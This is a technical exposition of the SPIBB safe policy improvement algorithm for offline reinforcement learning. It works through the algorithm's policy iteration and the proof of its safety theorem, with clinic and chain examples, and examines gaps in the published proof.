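If N∧ is 0, 𝔅 is empty, so Π_b contains every policy and the algorithm becomes Basic RL. At the clinic, this happens for any N∧ up to 2, and every patient then gets the alternative drug. If N∧ exceeds every count in the dataset, 𝔅 contains all pairs, Π_b contains only the baseline, and the algorithm returns it unchanged. According to Laroche and colleagues, the user should choose N∧ large enough for safety and small enough to leave room for improvement. The user controls N∧, but not the smallest count in the data, which determines whether the guarantee for Basic RL applies.

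The threshold reduces the risk of lucky samples but does not remove it. At the clinic, the alternative drug looks better than the standard drug if more than about 69% of its patients recover at once. With ten trials, at least seven patients have to recover at once, which happens in about 5% of datasets, compared with 16% for two trials. With 100 trials, the chance is roughly one in a billion.

More data can also move a pair out of 𝔅. If the clinic keeps its threshold of 10 and collects records of 10,000 patients, the alternative drug will have about 200 trials. Its estimated cure rate will then be close to the true one, and Π_b-SPIBB will drop it. True performance rises from 0.832 to 0.835. The gain is small because the doctors rarely prescribed the worse drug.

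### What the constraint gives up

The ICML paper derives the method from a more general optimisation problem. It replaces the percentile criterion with

max over π of ρ(π, M̂), subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M ∈ Ξ,

where Ξ is the set of admissible MDPs. The objective uses only the estimated model, so it needs no prior. The constraint still compares two policies in every admissible MDP, as the NP-hard robust-regret method does. Π_b-SPIBB avoids this comparison by searching only in Π_b, where Laroche and colleagues can bound the loss by a separate theorem.

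They acknowledge that the result is not optimal for the general problem. In the clinic, returns lie between 0 and 1, so moving 5% of the patients from one drug to the other can lower the expected return by at most 0.05, whatever the true cure rates are. With ζ = 0.05, the general problem would therefore allow the alternative drug's share to rise from 2% to at least 7%, and its solution would raise the share because the drug looks better in M̂. Π_b-SPIBB keeps the share at exactly 2%, even though the user has said that a loss of this size is acceptable. In return, it needs only about as much computation as Basic RL.

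In this example, the lost option would have been harmful because the alternative is the worse drug. If a rarely tried drug were better, the same rule would delay the improvement until more records were available, and the new policy would produce those records no faster than the old one.

### Policy iteration

Π_b-SPIBB finds its policy by policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The iteration can start from the baseline policy.

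To evaluate the current policy π, the algorithm computes its action values in the estimated model. They satisfy the equation

Q(x,a) = R̂(x,a) + γ · Σ P̂(x′|x,a) · π(a′|x′) · Q(x′,a′),

where the sum runs over all next states x′ and next actions a′. The value of an action is its estimated immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. There is one linear equation for each state-action pair, so a grid with 25 states and four actions has 100 equations with 100 unknowns.

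To improve the policy, the algorithm goes through the states one at a time. In each state it

1. gives every bootstrapped action its baseline probability;
2. finds the well-observed action with the highest Q;
3. gives that action all the remaining probability, which is the total share that the baseline gives to well-observed actions in that state.

The other well-observed actions get probability 0. If every action in the state is bootstrapped, no probability remains after the first step, so the policy in that state is the same as the baseline. The computation in each state grows linearly with the number of actions.

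This is the best choice that the constraint allows for the current action values. The constraint fixes how much the bootstrapped actions contribute to the policy's average Q in a state. The other actions share a fixed total weight, so their contribution is highest when all of that weight is on the one with the highest Q.

The algorithm then evaluates the new policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that this process converges to a policy with the highest performance in M̂ among all policies in Π_b. They describe the theorem as a direct application of the classical policy iteration theorem.

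To see why the classical theorem applies, we can build the constraint into the model. In each state, the only decision left is which well-observed action should get the free share of probability. Call this decision "choose a". Its consequences are an average: with the baseline's probabilities one of the bootstrapped actions occurs, and otherwise a does. Averaging the rewards and transition probabilities of M̂ in this way gives an ordinary finite MDP, with the same states and discount factor but no constraint. Every way of assigning the free shares in the original problem corresponds to a policy in the new one, with the same performance. (A policy could also split the free share among several actions. That gives an average of the undivided choices, so it cannot beat the best of them.)

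In an ordinary MDP, each improvement step produces a policy at least as good as the last one in every state. The new actions are chosen so that taking one once and then returning to the old policy does no harm, and the same holds for following the new policy for any number of steps. If the new policy is not strictly better in any state, no single change of action can improve on the current policy, so it is already optimal. The process cannot return to a policy it has improved on, and there are only finitely many assignments of the free shares (at most 4²⁵ on the grid), so it must stop at an optimum.

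The optimal policy is usually stochastic, but only because it copies the baseline's probabilities. Theorem 1 concerns only the estimated model. The safety theorem, Theorem 2 in the same paper, addresses how the policy performs in the true MDP.

A learner can also find this policy without building M̂. In Q-learning, which adjusts action values directly from recorded transitions, the target for a transition with reward r and next state x′ becomes

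r + γ · [ Σ over bootstrapped a′ of π_b(a′|x′)Q(x′,a′) + (free share in x′) · max over well-observed a′ of Q(x′,a′) ].

In a finite MDP, these targets have a unique solution, which equals the action values of the policy that the model-based algorithm finds (Laroche and colleagues, Theorem 3). Their neural-network version, SPIBB-DQN, fits a deep Q-network (DQN) to the same targets. When N∧ = 0, the first sum disappears and the targets are those of ordinary DQN. States rarely repeat exactly in the problems where SPIBB-DQN is used, so it has to replace the counts with estimates called pseudo-counts.

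### A state with four actions

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the improvement step with a single state and four actions. The second and third actions are well observed, and the first and fourth are in 𝔅. The last column of the table shows Basic RL's choice for comparison.

| Action | Estimated Q | Baseline | In 𝔅 | Π_b-SPIBB | Basic RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
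| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 1 |
| Estimated value of the state | | 2.6 | | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The bootstrapped actions a₁ and a₄ keep their shares of 0.1 and 0.2. The free share is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and all of it goes to a₃, the better of the two well-observed actions. The estimated value of the state rises from

0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.6

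to

0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.0.

The whole gain comes from moving a share of 0.4 from an action worth 2 to an action worth 3. Basic RL would put everything on a₄ and expect a value of 4. The constraint also keeps a₁, the action with the lowest estimate, because a few bad results are no more reliable than a few good ones. (Π_≤b-SPIBB would drop it.)

Now suppose that the estimate for a₄ came from a few lucky observations and its true value is 0, while the other three estimates are correct. Basic RL gets 0 instead of the expected 4. The baseline's true value is 1.8 and the new policy's is 2.2. Both are 0.8 below their estimates, and the new policy is still better by 0.4. The two policies give a₄ the same probability, so the error in its value cancels out of the comparison.

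The cancellation is exact only for a single decision, because in a longer problem the value of this state also affects earlier choices. Suppose that one well-observed action in an earlier state leads here, and another leads to a state whose value is known to be 2.5. Ignoring discounting, the first route is worth 3.0 in M̂, so the new policy takes it and actually gets 2.2. A baseline that nearly always took the other route would have done better. The loss is limited because the baseline gives a₄ a small probability, so an error of 4 in the action's value changes the value of the state by only 0.8. But errors on bootstrapped pairs can affect decisions elsewhere, so a proof of safety has to bound their effect.

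## The 2019 theorem and its proof, step by step

Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues provides such a bound. Let π_spibb be the policy that Π_b-SPIBB returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π_spibb, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ,

where

ζ = (4V_max / (1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|𝒳||𝒜|2^|𝒳| / δ) ) − [ρ(π_spibb, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)].

The square root, which we call ε, is the value of the error function e(x,a) for a pair with exactly N∧ observations. Every pair outside the bootstrapped set 𝔅 has at least N∧ observations, so its error bound is at most ε.

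The first term of ζ, 4εV_max/(1−γ), allows for estimation error and contains only quantities that the user knows or chooses before training. The term in square brackets is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the estimated model. The user can compute it after training, because M̂ and both policies are then known. This improvement is never negative, because Π_b contains the baseline.

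Suppose the allowance is 0.05 and the new policy outperforms the baseline by 0.03 in M̂. Then ζ is 0.02, and the new policy's true performance is at most 0.02 below the baseline's, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the improvement in M̂ were 0.08, ζ would be −0.03, and the theorem would guarantee a true improvement of at least 0.03.

In the definition of safe improvement, ζ is a tolerance that the user sets, but here it is calculated. Galesloot and colleagues say that users typically choose N∧ and δ and then compute ζ, and that a positive ζ allows the new policy to be worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues observed such losses in tests on random MDPs with a very good baseline. They comment that a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy, in the worst 1% of runs, is consistent with a theorem that guarantees only approximate improvement.

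Later papers write the second term differently. Engelen and colleagues replace it with a constant c, the baseline's performance in the estimated model minus the new policy's. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) omits it and states the bound for every starting state. The omission is valid because the improvement in M̂ is never negative, but the shorter bound can never be used to show that the new policy is better, because the allowance for error is always positive.

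### Why the usual comparison fails

The guarantee for Basic RL comes from comparing M* and M̂ one action at a time. Its proof bounds the error at every step by the largest error of any state-action pair. This would not work for Π_b-SPIBB, because its policy still takes the bootstrapped actions as often as the baseline does. A bootstrapped pair with two observations can have an L1 error close to 2, and an error of 2 would give a bound on the loss of 4V_max/(1−γ), although no two policies can differ by more than 2V_max.

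The errors cancel only when the problem consists of a single decision. In longer problems, the two policies visit states at different rates. If the new policy visits a state twice as often as the baseline does, an error in that state's bootstrapped actions affects the new policy's performance about twice as much as the baseline's.

The proof gets around this by using data on earlier, well-observed actions. A pair usually has a low count because the baseline seldom takes that action or seldom reaches that state, so the data contain little information about the action itself. But they may contain a great deal about what happens, on average, after an earlier action that is well observed. This average already includes the few cases in which the baseline went on to take the rare action, so it is sufficient for the proof if the new policy also takes the rare action at the baseline's rate.

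### Options that end at a well-observed choice

To use these averages, Laroche and colleagues rewrite the problem with options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh described in 1999. An option is a course of action that can last several steps. It consists of a set of states where it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each state it reaches.

For each action a, the proof defines an option o_a. It can start in state x only if the pair (x,a) is well observed. It takes action a and then, in each state it reaches, draws an action from the baseline. If the drawn action is bootstrapped, the option takes it and continues. If the drawn action is well observed, the option stops before taking it, and the policy makes a new choice. The probability of stopping in state x is therefore

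β(x) = the total probability that the baseline gives to well-observed actions in x.

All the options share this stopping rule. In a state where every action is bootstrapped, β(x) is 0, so any option that reaches the state continues and the policy has nothing to decide. A case may also begin with a bootstrapped action, before the policy has made any choice. The proof therefore starts every case with a "void" option, which follows the baseline until it first draws a well-observed action.

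A decision process whose actions can take different lengths of time is a semi-MDP. Discounting has to take the length into account, so an option that ends after k steps gets a weight of γ^k. Write

G(x′|x,o_a) = Σ over k of γ^k · P(o_a, started in x, ends in x′ after k steps).

The weights G of an option add up to at most γ because every option lasts at least one step. The option's reward is the expected discounted sum of the rewards received while it runs.

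Each policy π in Π_b has a counterpart in the semi-MDP that behaves identically and has the same performance. For each well-observed action a, the counterpart chooses o_a with probability π(a|x)/β(x) whenever an option stops in x. Options stop there with probability β(x), so the overall probability of taking a is again π(a|x).

Choosing a policy within Π_b is now an unconstrained choice among options. The options include everything that the constraint fixes, and no bootstrapped action remains a separate choice with its own error. Laroche and colleagues use the same construction to prove Theorem 1, on convergence. With the constraint gone, they can apply the known result that policy iteration finds the best policy of a semi-MDP.

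### A chain of three states

An invented example is a chain of three states with two actions each. In state 1, the action "forward" always leads to state 2. In state 2, the baseline takes a standard action 99% of the time and a rare action 1% of the time. The rare action leads to state 3 or back to state 1 with equal probability.

The dataset contains 400 uses of "forward". After them, the baseline took the standard action 396 times and the rare action four times, and the rare action happened to lead to state 3 every time. Suppose the rare action in state 2 is the only bootstrapped pair at a threshold of 100.

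In M̂, the rare action always leads to state 3, so the L1 error of its estimated transition probabilities is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This is below the error function's bound, which is 1.94 for four observations in a model of this size (with δ = 0.05).

The option for "forward" starts in state 1 and moves to state 2. It usually stops there immediately, because the baseline usually draws the standard action. Otherwise it takes the rare action and stops in state 1 or state 3, where both actions are well observed.

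| Where the option ends | Steps | True probability | Outcomes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 1 | 0.990 | 396 of 400 |
| State 3 | 2 | 0.005 | 4 of 400 |
| State 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 0 of 400 |

With γ = 0.9, outcomes after two steps have a weight of 0.81. The estimated weights of states 1 and 3 each differ from the true ones by 0.81 × 0.005, so the option's L1 error is about 0.008. This is less than a hundredth of the rare action's error of 1, because the option contains the rare action only 1% of the time. The error function for 400 observations is 0.19, well above the option's error.

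Only the standard action's option can start in state 2, so the new policy keeps the baseline's behaviour there and cannot take the rare action more often. The algorithm can still change the policy in states 1 and 3.

### Lemma 1: one policy in two models

The first step of the proof bounds how much the value of a single policy can differ between two semi-MDPs with the same options. Suppose that, for every option in every state where it can start, the rewards in the two models differ by at most εR_max and the weights G differ by at most ε in L1 distance. Lemma 1 then states that the action values of the policy differ by at most

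2εV_max / (1−γ).

The proof is a few lines of matrix algebra. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the policy's action values in the two models, written as rows with one entry for each state and option. Multiplying a row of action values by the policy matrix π gives the values of the states. Each model then satisfies the equation

Q = R + QπG,

in which an option's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state where it ends. Subtracting the equation for the second model from the equation for the first gives

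Q₁ − Q₂ = R₁ − R₂ + Q₁πG₁ − Q₂πG₂.

Adding and subtracting Q₂πG₁ separates the difference in values from the difference in models:

Q₁ − Q₂ = R₁ − R₂ + (Q₁ − Q₂)πG₁ + Q₂π(G₁ − G₂).

The unknown difference Q₁ − Q₂ now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left and solving gives

Q₁ − Q₂ = [R₁ − R₂ + Q₂π(G₁ − G₂)] · (I − πG₁)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

The square brackets contain the error from a single option. The rewards contribute at most εR_max. The entries of Q₂π are state values, which are at most V_max in absolute value, and the weights differ by at most ε in total, so the second part contributes at most εV_max.

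The inverse matrix adds up the errors from all later options. It equals I + πG₁ + (πG₁)² + …, and each further factor of G₁ multiplies the total weight by at most γ. The sum is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Together, the two bounds give

|Q₁ − Q₂| ≤ (εR_max + εV_max) / (1−γ) ≤ 2εV_max / (1−γ).

Petrik and colleagues use the same add-and-subtract step for ordinary MDPs, where the next state's value is multiplied by γ at each time step. If V_max equals R_max/(1−γ), a single reward is at most (1−γ)V_max, so the reward and transition errors sum to at most ε(1−γ)V_max + εγV_max = εV_max, without the factor of 2.

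Neither reduction is possible with options. An option can collect rewards over many steps, so its total reward may be as large as V_max, and the discount is already part of the weights G. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the tighter bound εV_max/(1−γ) also holds for options, but they say this "still has to be proven". Proving it would halve the error term in Theorem 2.

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) find another source of slack in the version for ordinary MDPs. The standard proof adds ε to the possible difference between the two models at every step, and the total can soon exceed the largest difference two distributions can have. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the models instead. Two distributions with an L1 distance of ε share 1 − ε/2 of their probability, so after t steps the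 two models still share at least (1 − ε/2)^t.

The gap between the standard bound and the new one can be large. Suppose all rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. For γ = 0.95, returns go up to 20, and the standard bound on the difference in value is 19, while the new bound is 9.7. For γ = 0.99, returns go up to 100, so the standard bound of 495 is uninformative, while the new bound is 83. Lobel and Parr construct two small MDPs whose values differ by exactly their bound, so no tighter bound exists in terms of the same quantities.

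They also extend the technique to options, but not to SPIBB. A similar refinement of Lemma 1 would probably be of little help to users who want a strong guarantee. The two bounds differ greatly only when both are a large fraction of the highest possible return. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 1.9 and 1.7.

### Proposition 1: estimating the options

Lemma 1 assumes that the estimated options are accurate. Proposition 1 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option's estimated weights are within ε of the true ones in L1 distance, and its estimated reward is within ε times the largest reward an option can collect. This holds if each option's first action has enough observations to bring the error function down to ε. An option can start only at a well-observed pair, so its first action always has at least N∧ observations.

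The data must come from the baseline, a requirement that Laroche and colleagues state in a footnote. After taking action a in state x, the baseline acts according to its own probabilities, as the option does after its first step. Each recorded use of a is therefore a sample run of the whole option, and the record shows where and when the run ended. In the chain, the 400 uses of "forward" are 400 runs of its option. If the data had come from a policy that took the rare action in state 2 half the time, those uses would be runs of a different option.

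They do not write out the proof of the proposition, remarking only that it resembles the one by Petrik and colleagues for ordinary MDPs, which rests on Weissman's inequality. For outcomes counted directly in the records, one change is enough. Weissman's argument uses the fact that both distributions add up to 1, but the weights of an option can have different totals in the two models. Instead, attach a plus or a minus sign to each possible end state. The L1 error is the largest signed sum of the differences, over all 2^|𝒳| ways of choosing the signs. For any fixed choice, each recorded run contributes a number between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n such numbers exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). A union bound over the choices of signs brings back the factor 2^|𝒳|, and a second one over the state-action pairs brings in |𝒳||𝒜|.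 (The options in M̂ combine separately estimated transitions, and the paper does not spell out why the same bound covers them.)

### Lemma 2: from one policy to two

Lemma 2 compares π_spibb with any other policy π in Π_b. Both policies have counterparts in the semi-MDPs built from M* and M̂. If the estimated options are as accurate as Proposition 1 states, Lemma 1 applies to each policy in turn:

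|ρ(π_spibb, M*) − ρ(π_spibb, M̂)| ≤ 2εV_max / (1−γ),

|ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π, M̂)| ≤ 2εV_max / (1−γ).

In the worst case, M̂ overestimates the new policy by the full amount and underestimates the other policy by the full amount. The two errors then add up, which is where the 4 in the theorem comes from:

ρ(π_spibb, M*) − ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_spibb, M̂) − ρ(π, M̂) − 4εV_max / (1−γ).

Proposition 1 concerns the options rather than any particular policy. If all the estimated options are accurate, the bound of Lemma 1 holds for every policy in Π_b at once. It therefore holds for the policy that Π_b-SPIBB selects, even though the algorithm chooses after seeing the data and so favours policies whose values the data happen to overestimate.

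The last step applies Lemma 2 to the baseline, which belongs to Π_b because it matches its own probabilities on 𝔅. Setting π = π_b gives Theorem 2, with ζ equal to 4εV_max/(1−γ) minus the improvement in M̂. The last line of the printed proof omits a factor of 2 inside the logarithm that the theorem statement includes. Scholl and colleagues also identify the exact copying of the baseline on 𝔅 as the property that makes the proof possible. If the new policy took a bootstrapped action more or less often than the baseline, the recorded runs would no longer be samples of its options.

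Lemma 2 treats the two policies separately, so the bound does not depend on how similar they are. If the new policy differs from the baseline only in one rarely reached state, most errors in M̂ affect both policies alike and largely cancel in the comparison, but the theorem still includes the full error allowance for each policy. The robust-regret method avoids this by comparing both policies within the same environment, which also makes the method NP-hard.

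### A threshold in place of the smallest count

The earlier guarantee for Basic RL depends on the count of the least observed state-action pair in the dataset. Simão and colleagues note that even on very small tasks this count is almost always zero, which makes the guarantee empty. Theorem 2 replaces that count with N∧. Laroche and colleagues call this the crucial difference between the two results, because the user can set N∧ but can't control the smallest count in a given dataset.

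Suppose a hospital's records have no observations for a thousand state-action pairs. Π_b-SPIBB puts these pairs into 𝔅 and copies the baseline there, and the error term in its guarantee is the same as if each pair had N∧ observations. A given ε requires the same number of observations as before, but only for the pairs where the algorithm can depart from the baseline.

The theorem does need a larger number for the same ζ. Wienhöft and colleagues solve the formula for N∧. Nobody knows the improvement in M̂ before training, so they set it to zero and obtain

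N∧ = (32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)) · log(2|𝒳||𝒜|2^|𝒳| / δ).

The every-pair condition for Basic RL has an 8 in place of the 32. The difference comes entirely from the factor of 2 in Lemma 1, which is squared in the required count. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a tighter bound holds, and if it does, the two requirements are the same.

The guarantee for Basic RL also bounds the distance to the best possible policy, while Theorem 2 compares the new policy only with the baseline. Lemma 2 also allows a comparison with the policy in Π_b that has the highest true performance, because it applies to every policy in that set. Since π_spibb performs at least as well as that policy in M̂, its true performance is at most 4εV_max/(1−γ) lower. If no pair is bootstrapped, Π_b contains all policies, so this becomes a bound on the distance from the optimum, like the one in the theorem of Petrik and colleagues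 but with twice the constant.

### Choosing the threshold

N∧ affects both terms of ζ. The allowance for error is proportional to 1/√N∧, so quadrupling the threshold halves the allowance. But a higher threshold also moves more pairs into 𝔅. The algorithm then has fewer policies to choose from, so the improvement in M̂ can only stay the same or fall.

In the earlier example of a state with four actions, moving probability from a₂ to a₃ raised the estimated value by 0.4. Suppose a₂ has 400 observations, a₃ has 100, and the two bootstrapped actions have fewer than five each. The algorithm makes the same change for any threshold N∧ from 5 to 100, so raising N∧ from 25 to 100 halves the allowance for error without reducing the gain. At 101, a₃ becomes a bootstrapped action too. Only a₂ is then well observed, so the policy in this state returns to the baseline and the gain of 0.4 is lost, while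 the allowance shrinks by just 0.5%.

In a problem with thousands of pairs, the gain falls in many small steps instead of one large one. Laroche and colleagues found that larger thresholds made the algorithm more conservative on their 25-state grid. Π_b-SPIBB gave unsafe results there only when low thresholds were combined with the smallest datasets, which had ten trajectories each.

When the threshold N∧ is above every count in the data, the formula overstates the possible loss. The algorithm returns the baseline, so the true loss and the improvement in M̂ are both zero, but the allowance for error is still positive, which makes ζ positive. N∧ must be large for ζ to be low, but a high ζ does not mean that the new policy is dangerous.

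### The horizon and the number of states

For a fixed V_max, the allowance for error is proportional to the horizon 1/(1−γ), so Laroche and colleagues describe the algorithm's safety as linear in the horizon.

The condition on V_max matters because V_max also grows with the horizon if the only known limit on returns is R_max/(1−γ). Doubling the horizon then quadruples the allowance and raises the required threshold sixteenfold. On the grid of Laroche and colleagues, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so V_max can be 1. The general limit for their discount factor of 0.95 would be 20, which would make the allowance 20 times larger and the required threshold 400 times larger.

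A linear dependence on the horizon is better than the exponential dependence of importance sampling. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* proposes a variant, Soft-SPIBB, that permits small changes on rarely observed pairs, with a bound that is cubic in the horizon. That bound also relies on an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next, and Scholl and colleagues show that for every discount factor, some MDPs violate this assumption.

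The factor 1/(1−γ) in Theorem 2 is somewhat conservative because it treats every option as if it lasted a single step. If every option lasted at least two steps, each weight would be at most γ² times the previous one, and the sum would be at most 1/(1−γ²), which is roughly half of 1/(1−γ) for γ close to 1. But options last long only where the baseline often takes bootstrapped actions, and the new policy has few choices to make there.

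As in the guarantee for Basic RL, the threshold needed for a given ζ grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The allowance at a fixed threshold grows with the square root of that number. With the same V_max, γ and δ, the ICU-Sepsis model needs a threshold about 20 times as high as the 25-state grid does.

The factor 2^|𝒳| appears because the proof must hold for every policy in Π_b. State values differ between policies, and an error in the transition probabilities does the most harm when it puts too much probability on the states with the highest values. The algorithm selects its policy using the same data that contain the errors, so the proof must allow for the worst combination of policy and error. Bounding the L1 error covers all possible state values at once.

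A bound on the values of one fixed policy does not need this factor, as the value-based algorithm of the 2017 preprint showed. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* uses such a bound on the baseline's action values to prove a safety theorem. The theorem covers new policies whose choices in every state look at least as good in M̂ as the baseline's, assuming the baseline makes all later decisions. The paper calls this condition a strong constraint that leads to conservative solutions. Π_b-SPIBB instead assumes that the new policy makes the later decisions, so it can plan several changes that improve the return only when made together.

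Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the dependence on the number of states from linear to logarithmic. They treat each transition as a series of steps with two possible outcomes, so 2² replaces 2^|𝒳| in the bound for a single step. However, an option can end in more states than a single action can lead to. In the chain, "forward" always leads to state 2, but its option can end in any of the three states.

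## What the proof assumes and where it is incomplete

Theorem 2 assumes a finite MDP with bounded rewards, a known baseline policy, and a dataset collected with that policy. The MDP has to be finite because the proof adds up failure probabilities over all |𝒳||𝒜| state-action pairs and 2^|𝒳| sets of next states. With infinitely many states, the sum would be infinite and the bound would be vacuous. In their 2022 review, Scholl and colleagues name continuous state spaces as perhaps the most important direction for future work, because existing attempts had no theoretical guarantee.

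The proof also assumes that the environment is an MDP, so the next state depends only on the recorded state and action. Suppose the clinic's doctors give the alternative drug mainly to patients who look strong, but the records don't include how strong a patient looks. The drug might cure 60% of those patients but only 40% of patients in general. More records would make the 60% estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for a policy that gives the drug to everyone. Π_b-SPIBB would classify the pair as well observed once its count reached N∧, even though the theorem would not apply.

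The user must know the baseline because the algorithm copies its probabilities. The baseline must also have collected the data, so that each recorded use of a well-observed action is a sample run of that action's option. In the 2017 preprint by Laroche and colleagues, Π_b-SPIBB required only that the baseline be known. The preprint's proof did not use options. It compared M* and M̂ one action at a time and bounded the one-step error only for well-observed pairs. But the value of a well-observed action also depends on what happens afterwards, when the policy may take bootstrapped actions, whose errors the proof did not bound. The ICML version addresses this problem by using options, which require the baseline to have collected the data.

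### When the baseline has to be estimated

Doctors do not write down the probabilities with which they prescribe, so π_b is often unknown. Simão and colleagues replace it with the observed frequency of each action in each state. They prove that, with N independent trajectories and probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′, the possible shortfall against the true baseline grows from ζ to

ζ + (2R_max / (1−γ)) · √( (3|𝒳||𝒜| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) ).

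Raising N∧ does not reduce the extra term. The paper explains that if it did, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do as well as that policy.

For the 25-state grid, with R_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, reducing the extra term to 0.05 takes about 100 million trajectories. One step of the proof is also informal. It applies the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had collected the data, on the grounds that the dataset is more probable under the estimated baseline than under the true one. But the original guarantee is for a baseline that does not depend on the dataset.

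### Observed options and computed options

Proposition 1, on the accuracy of the estimated options, relies on an analogy with the proof by Petrik and colleagues for single transitions. An option's outcomes can be estimated either by counting where each run of the option ended in the recorded trajectories, or by computing them from the estimated transition probabilities in M̂ and the known probabilities in π_b. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the counted estimates, which are averages over separate runs. However, Lemma 2 requires the computed estimates because it compares performance in M* with performance in M̂.

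The three-state chain shows the difference. The action "forward" in state 1 always leads to state 2. Suppose the baseline now takes the rare action in state 2 10% of the time, and this action still leads to state 3 or back to state 1 with equal probability. In 100 uses of "forward", the baseline happened to take the rare action only seven times, and five of those led to state 3.

| Where the option ends | True probability | Counted in the data | Computed from M̂ and π_b |
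|---|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.900 |
| State 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| State 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.029 |

The computed option gives the rare action its correct share of 10% and splits that share five to two. With γ = 0.9, its discounted L1 error is about 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the counted option. In this example the computed option can never be less accurate than the counted one, because both contain the error in the rare action's outcomes, and the counted option also contains the error in how often the baseline took that action.

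This is no longer true with two rare actions. Suppose the baseline takes actions A and B 10% of the time each, and both lead to states 3 and 1 with equal probability. Suppose also that A occurs seven times and leads to state 3 five times, while B occurs 13 times and also leads to state 3 five times. The counted option is exactly right, at 80, 10 and 10 out of 100, because the two deviations cancel. The computed option gives each action its correct weight, which undoes the cancellation and puts 0.110 on state 3 and 0.090 on state 1. The resulting error of 0.016 is tiny, but it means that a bound on the counted option is not automatically a bound on the computed one, and the proof lacks an argument connecting the two.

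### Actions that the data never show

The gap between the two can be large when the baseline spreads its choices over many actions. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a specialist, who picks uniformly at random among 10,000 combinations of four drugs at ten doses each. Every combination cures half the patients, and cured and uncured patients go on to separate follow-up states. The data contain 1,000 referrals, and about 500 of those patients were cured, so the counted option is accurate. But the records cover at most 1,000 of the combinations, so M̂ has no estimate for the rest, which the specialist picks at least 90% of the time.

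The computed option then depends on how the user fills the gap. If an unobserved action has no next state and no reward in M̂, the computed chance of recovery after a referral is about 5% instead of 50%. With γ = 0.9, the L1 error of the option is then at least 0.73 in every such dataset, whereas Proposition 1 would limit it to 0.58 for a threshold of 100 and δ = 0.05. If M̂ instead spreads the missing probability over the combinations that the specialist tried, the computed chance is close to 50%.

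Laroche and colleagues do not choose a convention in their theorem for action values where the count is zero, although they note in a later proof in the same paper that these values are undefined. Their 2017 experiments show that the choice matters, at least for Basic RL. They tried initial action values of V_max, zero and −V_max, and reported that the first two gave "awful performances".

If unobserved actions are assumed to earn nothing, a much larger version of the referral example would also violate the inequality in Theorem 2. Π_b-SPIBB would stop referring patients because referral has almost no value in M̂, and the switch would count as a large improvement in the formula for ζ. The theorem may still hold under other conventions, but its statement needs either a suitable rule for unobserved pairs or a limit on the probability the baseline gives them. In problems with few actions and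 long records, that probability may be small enough to ignore.

One possible repair is to build the semi-MDP from the counted options and search for the best policy there. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the model the algorithm actually uses, and unobserved actions cause no problem. This repair would require whole trajectories in their original order, while the published algorithm can work from separate transitions.

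### Counts that depend on the outcomes

Petrik and colleagues assume that the number of next-state samples drawn for each pair, N(x,a), is fixed beforehand. In recorded trajectories, the outcomes can affect this number. Suppose a course of treatment cures half the patients who take it, and each patient repeats it until it works. If the records contain one patient and ten courses, there must have been nine failures followed by one success, so the estimated cure rate must be 10%. Weissman's inequality for ten independent observations does not apply to this case.

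A standard argument solves this problem with a modest increase in N∧. It treats the outcomes for each state-action pair as a long list of independent draws made in advance, with the next entry used each time the baseline takes that action in that state. The inequality applies to the first n entries for any fixed n, so a union bound over all possible values of n covers whichever count occurs. This multiplies the expression inside the logarithm by the number of transitions in the dataset. With a million transitions, the logarithm rises from about 26 to 39 on the 25-state grid and from 510 to 524 for the ICU-Sepsis model, and N∧ rises in proportion.

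The bootstrapped set 𝔅 also comes from the data. This is harmless for single transitions, because the bound holds for all pairs at once, but it matters for options, because 𝔅 determines where they stop. If the rare action in state 2 of the chain has 99 observations and the threshold is 100, the option for "forward" runs through it. With one more observation, the option stops before it, and all the recorded runs have to be divided differently. For a fixed 𝔅, separate runs of an option are independent, because a run ends before the next well-observed action and so two runs from the same pair never overlap. But Hoeffding's inequality also requires the definition of a run to be fixed before the data are collected.

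A union bound over every possible 𝔅 would account for the dependence between 𝔅 and the estimates, but crudely. There are 2^(|𝒳||𝒜|) such sets, so the logarithm would grow by 69 on the grid, nearly quadrupling the threshold. For the ICU-Sepsis model it would grow by about 12,400, making the threshold some 25 times higher. Splitting the trajectories at random into two halves would require less additional data. The first half determines 𝔅, the second supplies the estimates of the options, and the error bound uses the counts from the second half. Laroche and colleagues use neither method, and their formula has no term for the dependence. The necessary increase in the threshold may be much smaller than the union bound suggests, because most of the possible sets could never arise from realistic data.

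### A guarantee from observed returns

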